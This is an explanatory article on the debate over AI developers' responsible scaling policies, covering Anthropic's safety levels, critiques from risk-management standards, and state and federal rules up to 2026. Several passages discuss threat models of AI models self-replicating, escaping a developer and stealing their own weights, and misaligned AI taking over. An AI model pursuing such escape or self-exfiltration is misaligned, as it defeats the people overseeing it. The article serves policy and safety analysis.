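# The debate over whether responsible scaling policies are adequate risk management

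## What a responsible scaling policy is and how the dispute began

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer states in advance which capabilities would make its current safeguards too weak for its models. The developer promises to have stronger safeguards ready by the time its models reach that point, or to pause. "Scaling" means making AI models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy by a major AI company on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the general idea and recommended it to other developers. By the end of October, people who agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe were publicly arguing over whether these policies were a sensible first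 step or a poor imitation of the risk management already used in other dangerous industries.

Developers of large AI models can predict that the next model will be better in general, but not when a model will acquire a particular skill, and some skills are dangerous. The policies are a response to this problem. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive compared it to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Developers therefore have to keep testing, and it helps to decide beforehand how to respond to the results.

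### The five parts of a policy

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), posted on 26 September under the group's earlier name, ARC Evals, listed five things a good policy should cover. One of its examples was a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Applied to that example, the five parts are as follows.

- Limits: the developer states which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be. Here the limit is the ability to give weapons expertise to people who lack it. A limit of this sort is a capability threshold.
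- Protections: the developer states which safeguards a model past the limit would need. For the bioweapons case ARC Evals named two. No user, inside the company or outside it, can get the model to help with a weapon, and nobody malicious can steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone who holds them can use to run the model.
- Evaluation: the developer sets a procedure for catching early signs that a model is approaching the limit.
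- Response: the developer says whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly. If it could not prevent misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would guard them as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.
- Accountability: the developer explains how it will make sure that staff carry out the commitments, how outsiders can check and criticise them, and how it will avoid rushed or hidden changes to the policy.

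The promise under "response" is a conditional pause, which could be very long for some abilities. ARC Evals thought that an AI able to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research, would require protections that depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody can predict, so a policy might commit its developer to an indefinite pause. The group also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. It acknowledged as a weakness of its scheme that testing models for catastrophic risks was a very new science, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constantly raising false alarms.

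### A worked example from Anthropic's first policy

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), written with advice from ARC Evals, turned the idea into commitments about the company's own models. This is the version that people argued about in 2023. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since then, and version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

That version covered only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. The policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

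| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for training and storing it | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic (a chess program, for example) | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Current good practice, such as usage rules and training the model to refuse harmful requests |
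| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that makes theft expensive for states; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Expert attempts to extract dangerous help must fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought its competitors' models were probably at that level too. A successor would count as ASL-3 if it could give someone planning a catastrophe substantially more help than search engines and textbooks do, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Either would count whether the model could already do it or needed extra tuning that cost less than 1% as much as its training.

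Anthropic published a provisional test for self-replication with five tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One task is to write a simple computer worm that carries a language model from machine to machine, and another is to add a feature to open-source software. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes at least half of the tasks, meaning three of the five. Anthropic had no comparable test for biological weapons and was still working out with outside experts which abilities mattered and how to measure them.

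If the new model passes three tasks, the next step depends on whether Anthropic has its ASL-3 containment measures ready. These are the safeguards for training and storing a model, mainly security that meets the standard in the table and limits on which employees may know the details of the training methods. If the measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and continues training.

If they are not ready, Anthropic pauses training and investigates. Its staff may conclude that the test was too sensitive and that the model is far from ASL-3. In that case, they write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model is close, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already passed the real threshold, the company immediately locks down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive,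 consider whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. However, the outcome depends heavily on the investigation, and the people who decide whether an alarm was false work for the company that wants to continue training.

The policy sets separate deployment measures for using the model, so a model could be safe enough to train under the policy but not safe enough to use. Before the model is used, world-class experts must red-team it, which means deliberately trying to extract help that would significantly enable a catastrophe, and they must fail. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject. The company must also use automated systems to monitor for misuse and keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. These rules also cover use by Anthropic's own employees.

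The timing of the tests matters as much as their content, because a model can cross a threshold in the middle of training. Anthropic committed to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches the alarm level and finds nothing. The next test comes at just under four times that level and raises the alarm, with effective compute still a factor of about 1.5 below the dangerous level.

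The arithmetic works only if the sixfold margin is real. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy updates includes an admission from October 2024 that the company had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

Anthropic also had to define ASL-4 before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests raised an alarm. This meant specifying which capabilities would put a model at that level and how Anthropic would test for early signs of them. Version 1.0 sets the deadline before Anthropic trains its first ASL-3 model, though people often describe it as later, before scaling past ASL-3. In its public announcement of the policy, Anthropic also promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before training its first ASL-3 model.

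The company compared this way of working to "building the airplane while flying it", since nobody had yet built the systems that the higher levels describe. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the world's main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or might be able to survive and copy itself in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Its developer would need security that made theft prohibitively costly even for states, and positive evidence that the model would not work against the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left the later levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood the abilities they would involve.

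Anthropic relied mostly on its own institutions for accountability. A Responsible Scaling Officer reports every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel without a financial stake in the company. The board must approve any change after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text before it takes effect. The company also reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments.

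### The participants and the events of autumn 2023

A small group had developed the idea. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. ARC Evals was still part of Christiano's centre that autumn; it announced its independence and new name, METR, on 4 December. So the supporters who spoke up in October were largely defending their own work, and they were open about it.

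Most of the exchange took place on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The forum's index page, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), gives the dates. Evan Hubinger, then a research scientist at Anthropic, posted *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) on 14 October and disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy. He was addressing people who campaigned for a general pause in AI development, a demand he found too vague for companies or governments to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could push for an RSP to include that condition.

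Christiano, who had recently spent time refining and advocating for responsible scaling policies, followed on 24 October with *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction and listed improvements he still wanted, including tests with a clearer relation to risk, outside audits of the company's security, and independent oversight of changes to the policy.

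The main criticism came a day later, when Siméon Campos of SaferAI published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Risk management generally means showing that the risk from an activity is below an agreed risk threshold, which is a stated limit on how likely and how severe the harm may be. ASL-3, by contrast, is a threshold for what a model can do. Campos argued that RSPs lacked core parts of risk management. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies (CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC), and four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. He had a professional interest of his own, since he wanted developers to start from the kind of standards he worked on.

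On 26 October, ARC Evals edited its page in response to readers who worried that the group would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause. The page now includes a statement that the group expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Karnofsky published his post *We're Not Ready* on 27 October 2023. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but wrote in his own name, and he had spent much of the preceding months helping to get RSPs adopted. He opened by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development now, and that he backed RSPs as a compromise with people who did not share his estimate of the danger.

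By then the argument was relevant to government policy. In September, the UK's Technology Secretary had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on the same day as Karnofsky's post, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). The request covered nine areas, and the accompanying guidance, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), listed "responsible capability scaling" first. Anthropic welcomed this in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

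Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended the UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Amodei presented Anthropic's policy there as a prototype for regulation. One roundtable discussed how developers should scale responsibly. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* (2023), a summary on LessWrong, reports that the roundtable found company policies "promising, but probably not sufficient", and concluded that improvements should come in months rather than years and that governance was also needed.

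Christiano, Karnofsky and ARC Evals would have accepted that verdict, since all of them had written that voluntary policies were not enough. They disagreed with Campos about what the policies achieve in the meantime. The dispute is partly about whether an RSP manages risk adequately, given that it sets thresholds for what a model can do but none for how much harm is acceptable. It is also about whether such policies make it easier or harder for governments to adopt stronger rules.

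## The case for the policies as a step toward regulation, and the demand for binding rules instead

Holden Karnofsky supported RSPs, although he thought the danger called for much stronger measures. In *We're Not Ready*, he estimated a 10% to 90% risk that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, would run the world if developers built very powerful systems fairly soon and on roughly their current path. He also thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, too soon for protections to be ready. Good enough information security takes years to build, and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, needed breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

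Karnofsky preferred a worldwide pause enforced by governments. The pause would have covered general improvements in AI capabilities, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms that speed up progress. Developers could have resumed once they knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would then have stopped again. He thought this cycle might plausibly last for decades.

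Karnofsky was unsure what campaigning for such a pause would produce in practice, so he did not campaign for one. If a government banned large training runs but did not restrict work on chips and algorithms, both would keep improving during the ban, and developers could advance much faster once it ended than they otherwise would have. If a rule were loosely enforced, cautious developers would obey it while others raced ahead. Karnofsky guessed, with little confidence, that a moratorium legislated in the US with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because of the signal it would send abroad. He also guessed, again with little confidence, that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next administration was likely to overturn it and it had no effect on chips or algorithms.

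By contrast, people with very different estimates of the risk could support an RSP. Someone who finds catastrophic AI far-fetched gives up little by promising to pause if a model is found to be able to help build a biological weapon. People who expect safety research to keep up, or who worry mainly about the US losing its lead, can make the same promise. Once they agree that some test results would justify a pause, they can argue about which results, and the conditions can become stricter over time. Karnofsky also thought good regulation would be very hard to design, so it would help if companies made a first attempt and others learned from its faults.

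He recognised the risk that governments would treat the policies as sufficient. But he argued that if there was strong political support for rules that went well beyond what companies wanted, lawmakers would treat the industry's own policies as a minimum. Without that support, he thought industry standards that included a conditional pause would be a major improvement on having none. This reasoning works only if the policies don't change the level of political support. Critics feared that the policies would weaken it by reassuring politicians who would otherwise have acted.

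Karnofsky's readers also disputed how much support a full pause had. Geoffrey Miller commented under the post that surveys showed considerable public backing for a strongly enforced global pause. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the public might support a pause on scaling, but probably not one that also covered hardware. He argued that a hardware pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, causing large job losses and a fall in the stock market. Both points can be true, since people may favour slowing AI in a survey and still oppose the economic damage from the version that Karnofsky thought would work.

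### Karnofsky's timetable for regulation

Karnofsky restated the idea a year later for a policy audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is the kind of promise an RSP contains, but a regulator can also impose it. His main example was again help with weapons, and he put rough numbers on the limit. He described a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would reach the limit if its advice gave that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his example, a developer without the necessary safeguards should not even store such a model.

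In the paper's example timeline, more companies and other institutions would publish voluntary commitments over the following one to two years. Formal industry standards and outside audits would then begin to gain importance. Policymakers could start to write regulations based on the practices that had proved workable, conceivably as soon as late 2026, about two years after the paper. Karnofsky thought it was probably still too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments.

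He acknowledged that the commitments might not be developed enough to contain very dangerous capabilities if these arrived within a few years. He expected developers to break voluntary promises when large commercial opportunities were at stake, and wrote that governments should regulate them more strictly than they would regulate themselves.

### The tenfold reduction

Paul Christiano believed that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk roughly tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe and lead developers to manage the risk or pause. A tenfold cut would reduce a 10% risk of extinction to 1%, and Karnofsky's range to between 1% and 9%. Christiano accepted that people could reasonably refuse to call a company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction. He also said that a more pessimistic person might still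 see a risk above 10% after every developer had adopted a very good policy.

The tenfold figure was a judgement about an ideal policy, and Christiano thought Anthropic's first version was far from ideal. The overall reduction in risk also depends on who adopts such a policy. Suppose half of a 10% risk comes from developers with very good RSPs and half from developers with none. The policies reduce the first 5% to 0.5% and leave the other 5% unchanged, so the total only falls to 5.5%. Christiano wanted regulation as well, partly because he thought voluntary commitments were unlikely to be universal or to have adequate oversight.

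He expected RSPs to help bring regulation about by giving lawmakers information about existing practice, making serious precautions seem legitimate, and giving the public a specific text to criticise. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made regulation harder. He also thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be acting, for example by requiring better protections before anyone trained a larger model, or by limiting how quickly the computing power behind the leading models could grow.

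Evan Hubinger, who regarded an RSP as a pause with its conditions written down, described how a company policy might become law. Developers would first commit to stop at certain capabilities. The strictest conditions would apply only to future models, so companies would find them easier to accept than an immediate halt. Once most developers had made these commitments and a few were scaling without them, governments would have an obvious problem to solve and would make the commitments compulsory. The rules deliberately leave a gap, because nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of taking over is safe. Hubinger hoped that researchers would fill it by learning what happens inside the models. If they failed, the rules would block further scaling.

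This is a real pause, potentially a permanent one, only if governments take over before companies reach the gap. Until then, each company judges its own compliance, as under Anthropic's first policy.

### The demand for binding rules

Siméon Campos wanted governments to require full risk management, including limits on the risk itself. Writing as simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, he proposed that every RSP state that it was not a recommendation for public policy and point to a separate document with measures that would be sufficient. Each company could also promise to follow those measures if all other large developers did the same, enforcement was reliable, and governments allowed them to cooperate despite competition law. That would address the usual objection that a company cannot be careful alone.

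Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version of RSPs by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation or the country's position in an international race. Policymakers would struggle to tell a weak version from a strong one because the policies did not quantify the remaining risk. They would probably accept the weak version because it seemed to require no trade-off between safety and capabilities. In this view, a weak policy is worse than an obvious gap in the law because it takes the place of a better rule.

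Others wanted governments to stop the largest projects outright. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a paper from the campaign group Control AI, called for an international ban on training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT, with an exemption for a single internationally governed institution. A company planning a model below the cap but above a lower danger threshold would first have to give a regulator positive evidence that the model was safe. They argued that RSPs reverse this burden of proof, because development continues until someone shows that a model is dangerous. By then the dangerous model already exists, and with extinction at stake, the warning may come too late.

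They overstated their case when they wrote that an RSP need not specify whether a company would pause after finding a dangerous capability. ARC Evals had made this one of the five parts of a good policy, and Anthropic's first version contained such a commitment. Their complaint about enforcement was stronger, because the escape clause ARC Evals had suggested would let each company decide for itself which competitors were reckless enough to justify breaking its own limits.

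In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the policies that companies had submitted before the Bletchley summit. He judged none of them close to adequate, though he ranked Anthropic's first. He welcomed the practice of naming conditions for a pause as a first step toward not advancing at all. His main objection was that developers scaled up by default unless something stopped them. He would have preferred them to hold still unless they could show a real need to continue. He wanted governments to limit computing power, halt the development of better chips indefinitely, and appoint independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each company. He also asked what governments would do if the leading companies stopped and small research groups were close behind, a problem that no company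 policy can solve.

Control AI campaigned against any endorsement of scaling policies at the summit. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that the group reversed such an endorsement and kept it out of the communiqué. This is the group's own account, and any success was brief, since governments got companies to promise to write such policies at the next summit, six months later.

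### Hubinger and Campos on how much time there was

Hubinger commented on Campos's essay within hours. He found the essay frustrating because it was almost entirely about whether the existing RSPs were sufficient. He agreed that they were not, and did not think anyone's position depended on that question. He wrote that the real disagreement was about the effect on policy, which Campos had covered in one short paragraph. Hubinger believed that enacting RSPs in law would make better laws easier to pass later. He expected new opportunities to legislate to keep coming "in rapid succession" as AI became more important to the economy.

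Campos had written in that paragraph that the risks would become severe too soon to leave much time for updating a weak regulation once it was in place. He had seen no evidence that such frameworks improve substantially within a few years. In aviation they had improved over decades, and after crashes. The two men were therefore making different predictions about the same few years, three of which had passed by December 2026.

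### What governments required, 2024 to 2026

The first result was another voluntary promise, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later. The text, which the Carnegie Endowment paper reproduces, goes further than a typical RSP of 2023. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, called the promise perhaps the best available short of everyone adopting a specific RSP,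 but said that hardly anyone checked what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them.

California's legislature then passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public a false sense of security.

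Later measures have mostly required developers to publish and report.

| Measure | Published framework | Independent audit | Set level of safety | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024), voluntary | Yes | No | Each company sets its own | Yes, if risk stays above the company's own limit |
| California SB 1047 (2024), vetoed | Yes | Yes, yearly | Yes, no "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No release while that risk remains |
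| EU code of practice (2025), a voluntary way to meet legal duties | Full text to the regulator, public summary where needed | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Each company sets its own | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No |

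SB 53 falls between a voluntary policy and a binding rule. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but the developer writes the framework and can limit what the state can enforce by promising little. It may also revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The New York law has a similar design but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois statute as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

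The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its terms include internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and it leaves room for future federal legislation (Free Press Journal (2026), *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). The signatories call it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

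Some members of Congress wanted stronger regulation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is close to the licensing that critics of RSPs had demanded. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

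Anthropic's chief executive had by then moved partway toward these proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a general pacing of the most advanced development, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. The last two resemble the limit on growth that Christiano had suggested to governments in 2023. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

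Hubinger was right that opportunities to legislate would keep coming. California returned to the subject a year after the veto, two more states followed, and Illinois added an audit requirement that California had left out. But Campos better predicted what lawmakers would accept. No US law in the table sets a level of safety or requires a pause, and SB 53 makes a company's own policy legally binding, much as he had feared. The timing also gives his argument some support, since Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, while Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI was already surpassing people in one domain after another and had reached the most dangerous stage of its development.

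### What the policies caused

It is easier to show that RSPs influenced the form of later rules than that they made regulation more likely. At Seoul, companies promised to write essentially the same kind of document. An earlier Transformer article compared a proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy, which matches government responses to specific capabilities in advance, with the if-then commitments that METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government had pioneered. When California required published frameworks in 2025, the companies it was regulating had already shown that they could write them, which is the kind of help Christiano and Karnofsky had predicted.

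California might have passed a law even without RSPs. The more immediate causes of SB 53 were Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the report of an expert group he convened afterward. Growing public concern and more capable models would have put pressure on lawmakers either way. Publishing an RSP also did not commit a company to supporting binding rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such policies before the vote on SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened its enforcement, then wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

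## The case that the policies fall short of risk-management standards

Siméon Campos argued that a company manages a risk only when it can show that the risk is below a level set in advance, so a company that has to answer "we don't know" has failed. He compared a nuclear power plant with GPT-5, then a future model. Engineers can argue that a plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe, because they know how reactors work and fail. Nobody could make the same argument about a large language model, because even its developers did not understand why it worked.

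Campos described six steps that most dangerous industries follow in some form. For an AI developer they would be as follows.

1. Set a tolerance: the developer decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept, for instance a 1% chance of killing more than 1% of people.
2. Identify risks: it searches systematically for everything that could go wrong when it trains the model or lets people use it.
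3. Assess them: it estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and compares them with the tolerance.
4. Treat them: it changes the project until every risk is within the tolerance. It can add oversight, but it can also make the model less general or study it until it understands it better.
5. Monitor: it keeps checking that the estimates hold and that it has missed nothing major.
6. Report: it tells the people exposed to the risk how large the risk is and what it is doing about it.

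Capability tests are central to an RSP, but in this scheme they belong mainly to the fifth step. Campos valued them there, but objected that developers were using them instead of setting a risk tolerance and assessing the risk.

### The comparison with ISO 31000

Campos then compared the five parts of an RSP, as ARC Evals had listed them, with ISO 31000, the general risk-management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization.

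| Part of an RSP | Closest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing from RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Risk criteria: how much risk, and of what type, the organisation will take | Any stated likelihood of harm, and an argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
| Protections and evaluation | Risk analysis and risk evaluation | A systematic search for risks and an estimate of their level; dangers from several capabilities acting together |
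| Response | Risk treatment plans | A reason to think the safeguards reduce risk far enough |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review, recording and reporting | Little, except that people exposed to the risk should hear about it before the developer takes it |

His example for the third row was the theft of a model. He thought Anthropic's planned security for ASL-3 models left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal one, and he knew of no RSP supporter who denied it. Anthropic had not estimated the consequences of such a theft, so it had no basis for calling the security sufficient.

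The comparison makes ISO 31000 look somewhat stronger than it is. Organisations choose their own risk criteria under the guidelines, so a developer could accept a very high chance of disaster and still follow every step. Campos himself called the standard and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894, insufficient. He reported that most people working on European standards considered the two documents weak, and that risk experts from industries such as medical devices considered them extremely weak. He also credited ARC Evals with useful detail that the two documents lacked, including technical tests, safety margins and descriptions of how particular harms could occur. He wanted developers to keep this material and add it to a risk-management framework.

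### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In ARC Evals' bioweapons example, a model would reach the limit if it could guide most people with any life sciences degree through developing a weapon about as effectively as specialists with PhDs could without AI. Campos asked why the limit was set at a majority. Nobody could tell from the policy whether the danger would be acceptable if only 10% of these graduates could do it, because the policy specified an ability but not what probability of mass death would be too high.

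Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a catastrophic attack. Ten people a year try to use the model for such an attack, and with its help each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The annual risk is then about 1%, a hundred times the limit. Safeguards that stop 99 attempts in 100 would bring the risk down to the limit, but if a hundred people tried instead of ten, it would be ten times the limit even with those safeguards. The model's capabilities are the same in all three cases, so it crosses a capability threshold either in all of them or in none.

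Holden Karnofsky's 2024 version of the threshold came closer to describing the overall risk, since it included the chance that a novice who tries will succeed. But the overall risk also depends on how many people try and what stops them.

In its first policy, Anthropic described some likelihoods in words rather than numbers. It judged that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely" to keep itself running outside the company and "unlikely" to get past basic security and steal its own weights. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found the two higher figures alarming. If a model did escape, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been very unlucky.

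Combining the two claims makes the range wider. If the events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100 when each has a 1 in 10 chance, and 1 in a million when each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. But a model able to get past the security measures is probably also better at surviving outside, so the events are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, the chance of both is the same as the chance of one.

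### The nuclear figures and the extinction estimates

As an example of a numerical standard, Campos cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor designs have a theoretical core-damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. US utilities set the limit at once in 100,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million. He had also asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers to estimate the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. He reported estimates above 1%, and up to 5% if developers' ability to measure capabilities did not improve.

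A constant annual risk of 1% adds up to about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a constant annual risk of 5% adds up to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A reactor that only just meets the requirement has about a 0.1% chance of core damage over the same period.

This comparison is loose, and its faults don't all bias it the same way. Core damage may harm nobody outside the plant, while extinction kills everyone, so the frequencies alone understate how much worse the estimated AI risk is. But the nuclear requirement applies to each reactor separately. If 400 reactors only just met it, the whole industry would have about a 4% chance of core damage each year, or one accident every 25 years on average. The ten-year calculation also assumes a constant rate, although developers replace their models within months and the safeguards change too.

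The informal poll is weak evidence. Campos polled people around him and did not report how many there were, how he worded the question or why they answered as they did. Experience since then cannot settle the matter either. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, about a year and a half before December 2026. Over that period, someone who believed the 5% figure would have expected about a 93% chance of survival, and someone who believed the 1% figure about 98%.

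### An incomplete list of risks, and a proposed test

Accurate estimates of every listed risk will still add up to too low a total if the list leaves out something important. This was Campos's second main complaint. He wrote that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident there was possible, and that at Fukushima everything went wrong at once. An RSP starts from a few capabilities that the company already worries about, and the procedure doesn't require it to look for others.

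He proposed a way to check Anthropic's policy. An independent body would choose forecasters, risk-management experts and AI risk experts with a representative range of views and no conflicts of interest. They would estimate the annual chance that each of five states (China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Iran) steals an ASL-3 system, and the chance that a stolen system leaks further or that someone uses it for biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. They would also estimate the chance of catastrophic misuse in general and of a catastrophic accident before the tests for ASL-4 raised an alarm. Anthropic would supply information about the system and its procedures. The method would be public, though the answers about theft might stay private because publishing them could be dangerous.

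The test would at least expose the disagreement. If a careful panel gave answers near 1 in 10,000, Campos's informal poll would look badly wrong, but if the answers were near 1%, Anthropic would have to explain why it considered that acceptable.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Evan Hubinger replied that he already agreed the existing RSPs were insufficient and cared more about their effect on policy. His reply left open whether the numbers Campos wanted would be meaningful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, took up that question and agreed with much of Campos's argument. It described risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds and noted that other industries use them routinely. US aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and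 landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Setting a limit in advance also stops a company from seeing a risk estimate and then deciding that this level of risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues thought AI risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst harms are rare events that nobody has observed. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A company facing a strict risk limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easier. To make it harder, Koessler and colleagues suggested that separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it.

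A company would also have to choose an acceptable level of risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The company could choose a level within or outside that range for AI, whose possible harms and benefits are much larger. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimacy to make this choice.

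They recommended combining the two kinds of threshold. A company first sets a limit on risk, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and then works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. In the invented example above, with ten attempts a year and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model reaches that level when it gives each attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The company would then base its decisions mainly on this capability threshold and treat direct risk estimates as one consideration among several.

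This would answer Campos's question about where the bioweapons limit comes from, but it would not always make the limit stricter. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely it was, and that this could make thresholds too restrictive.

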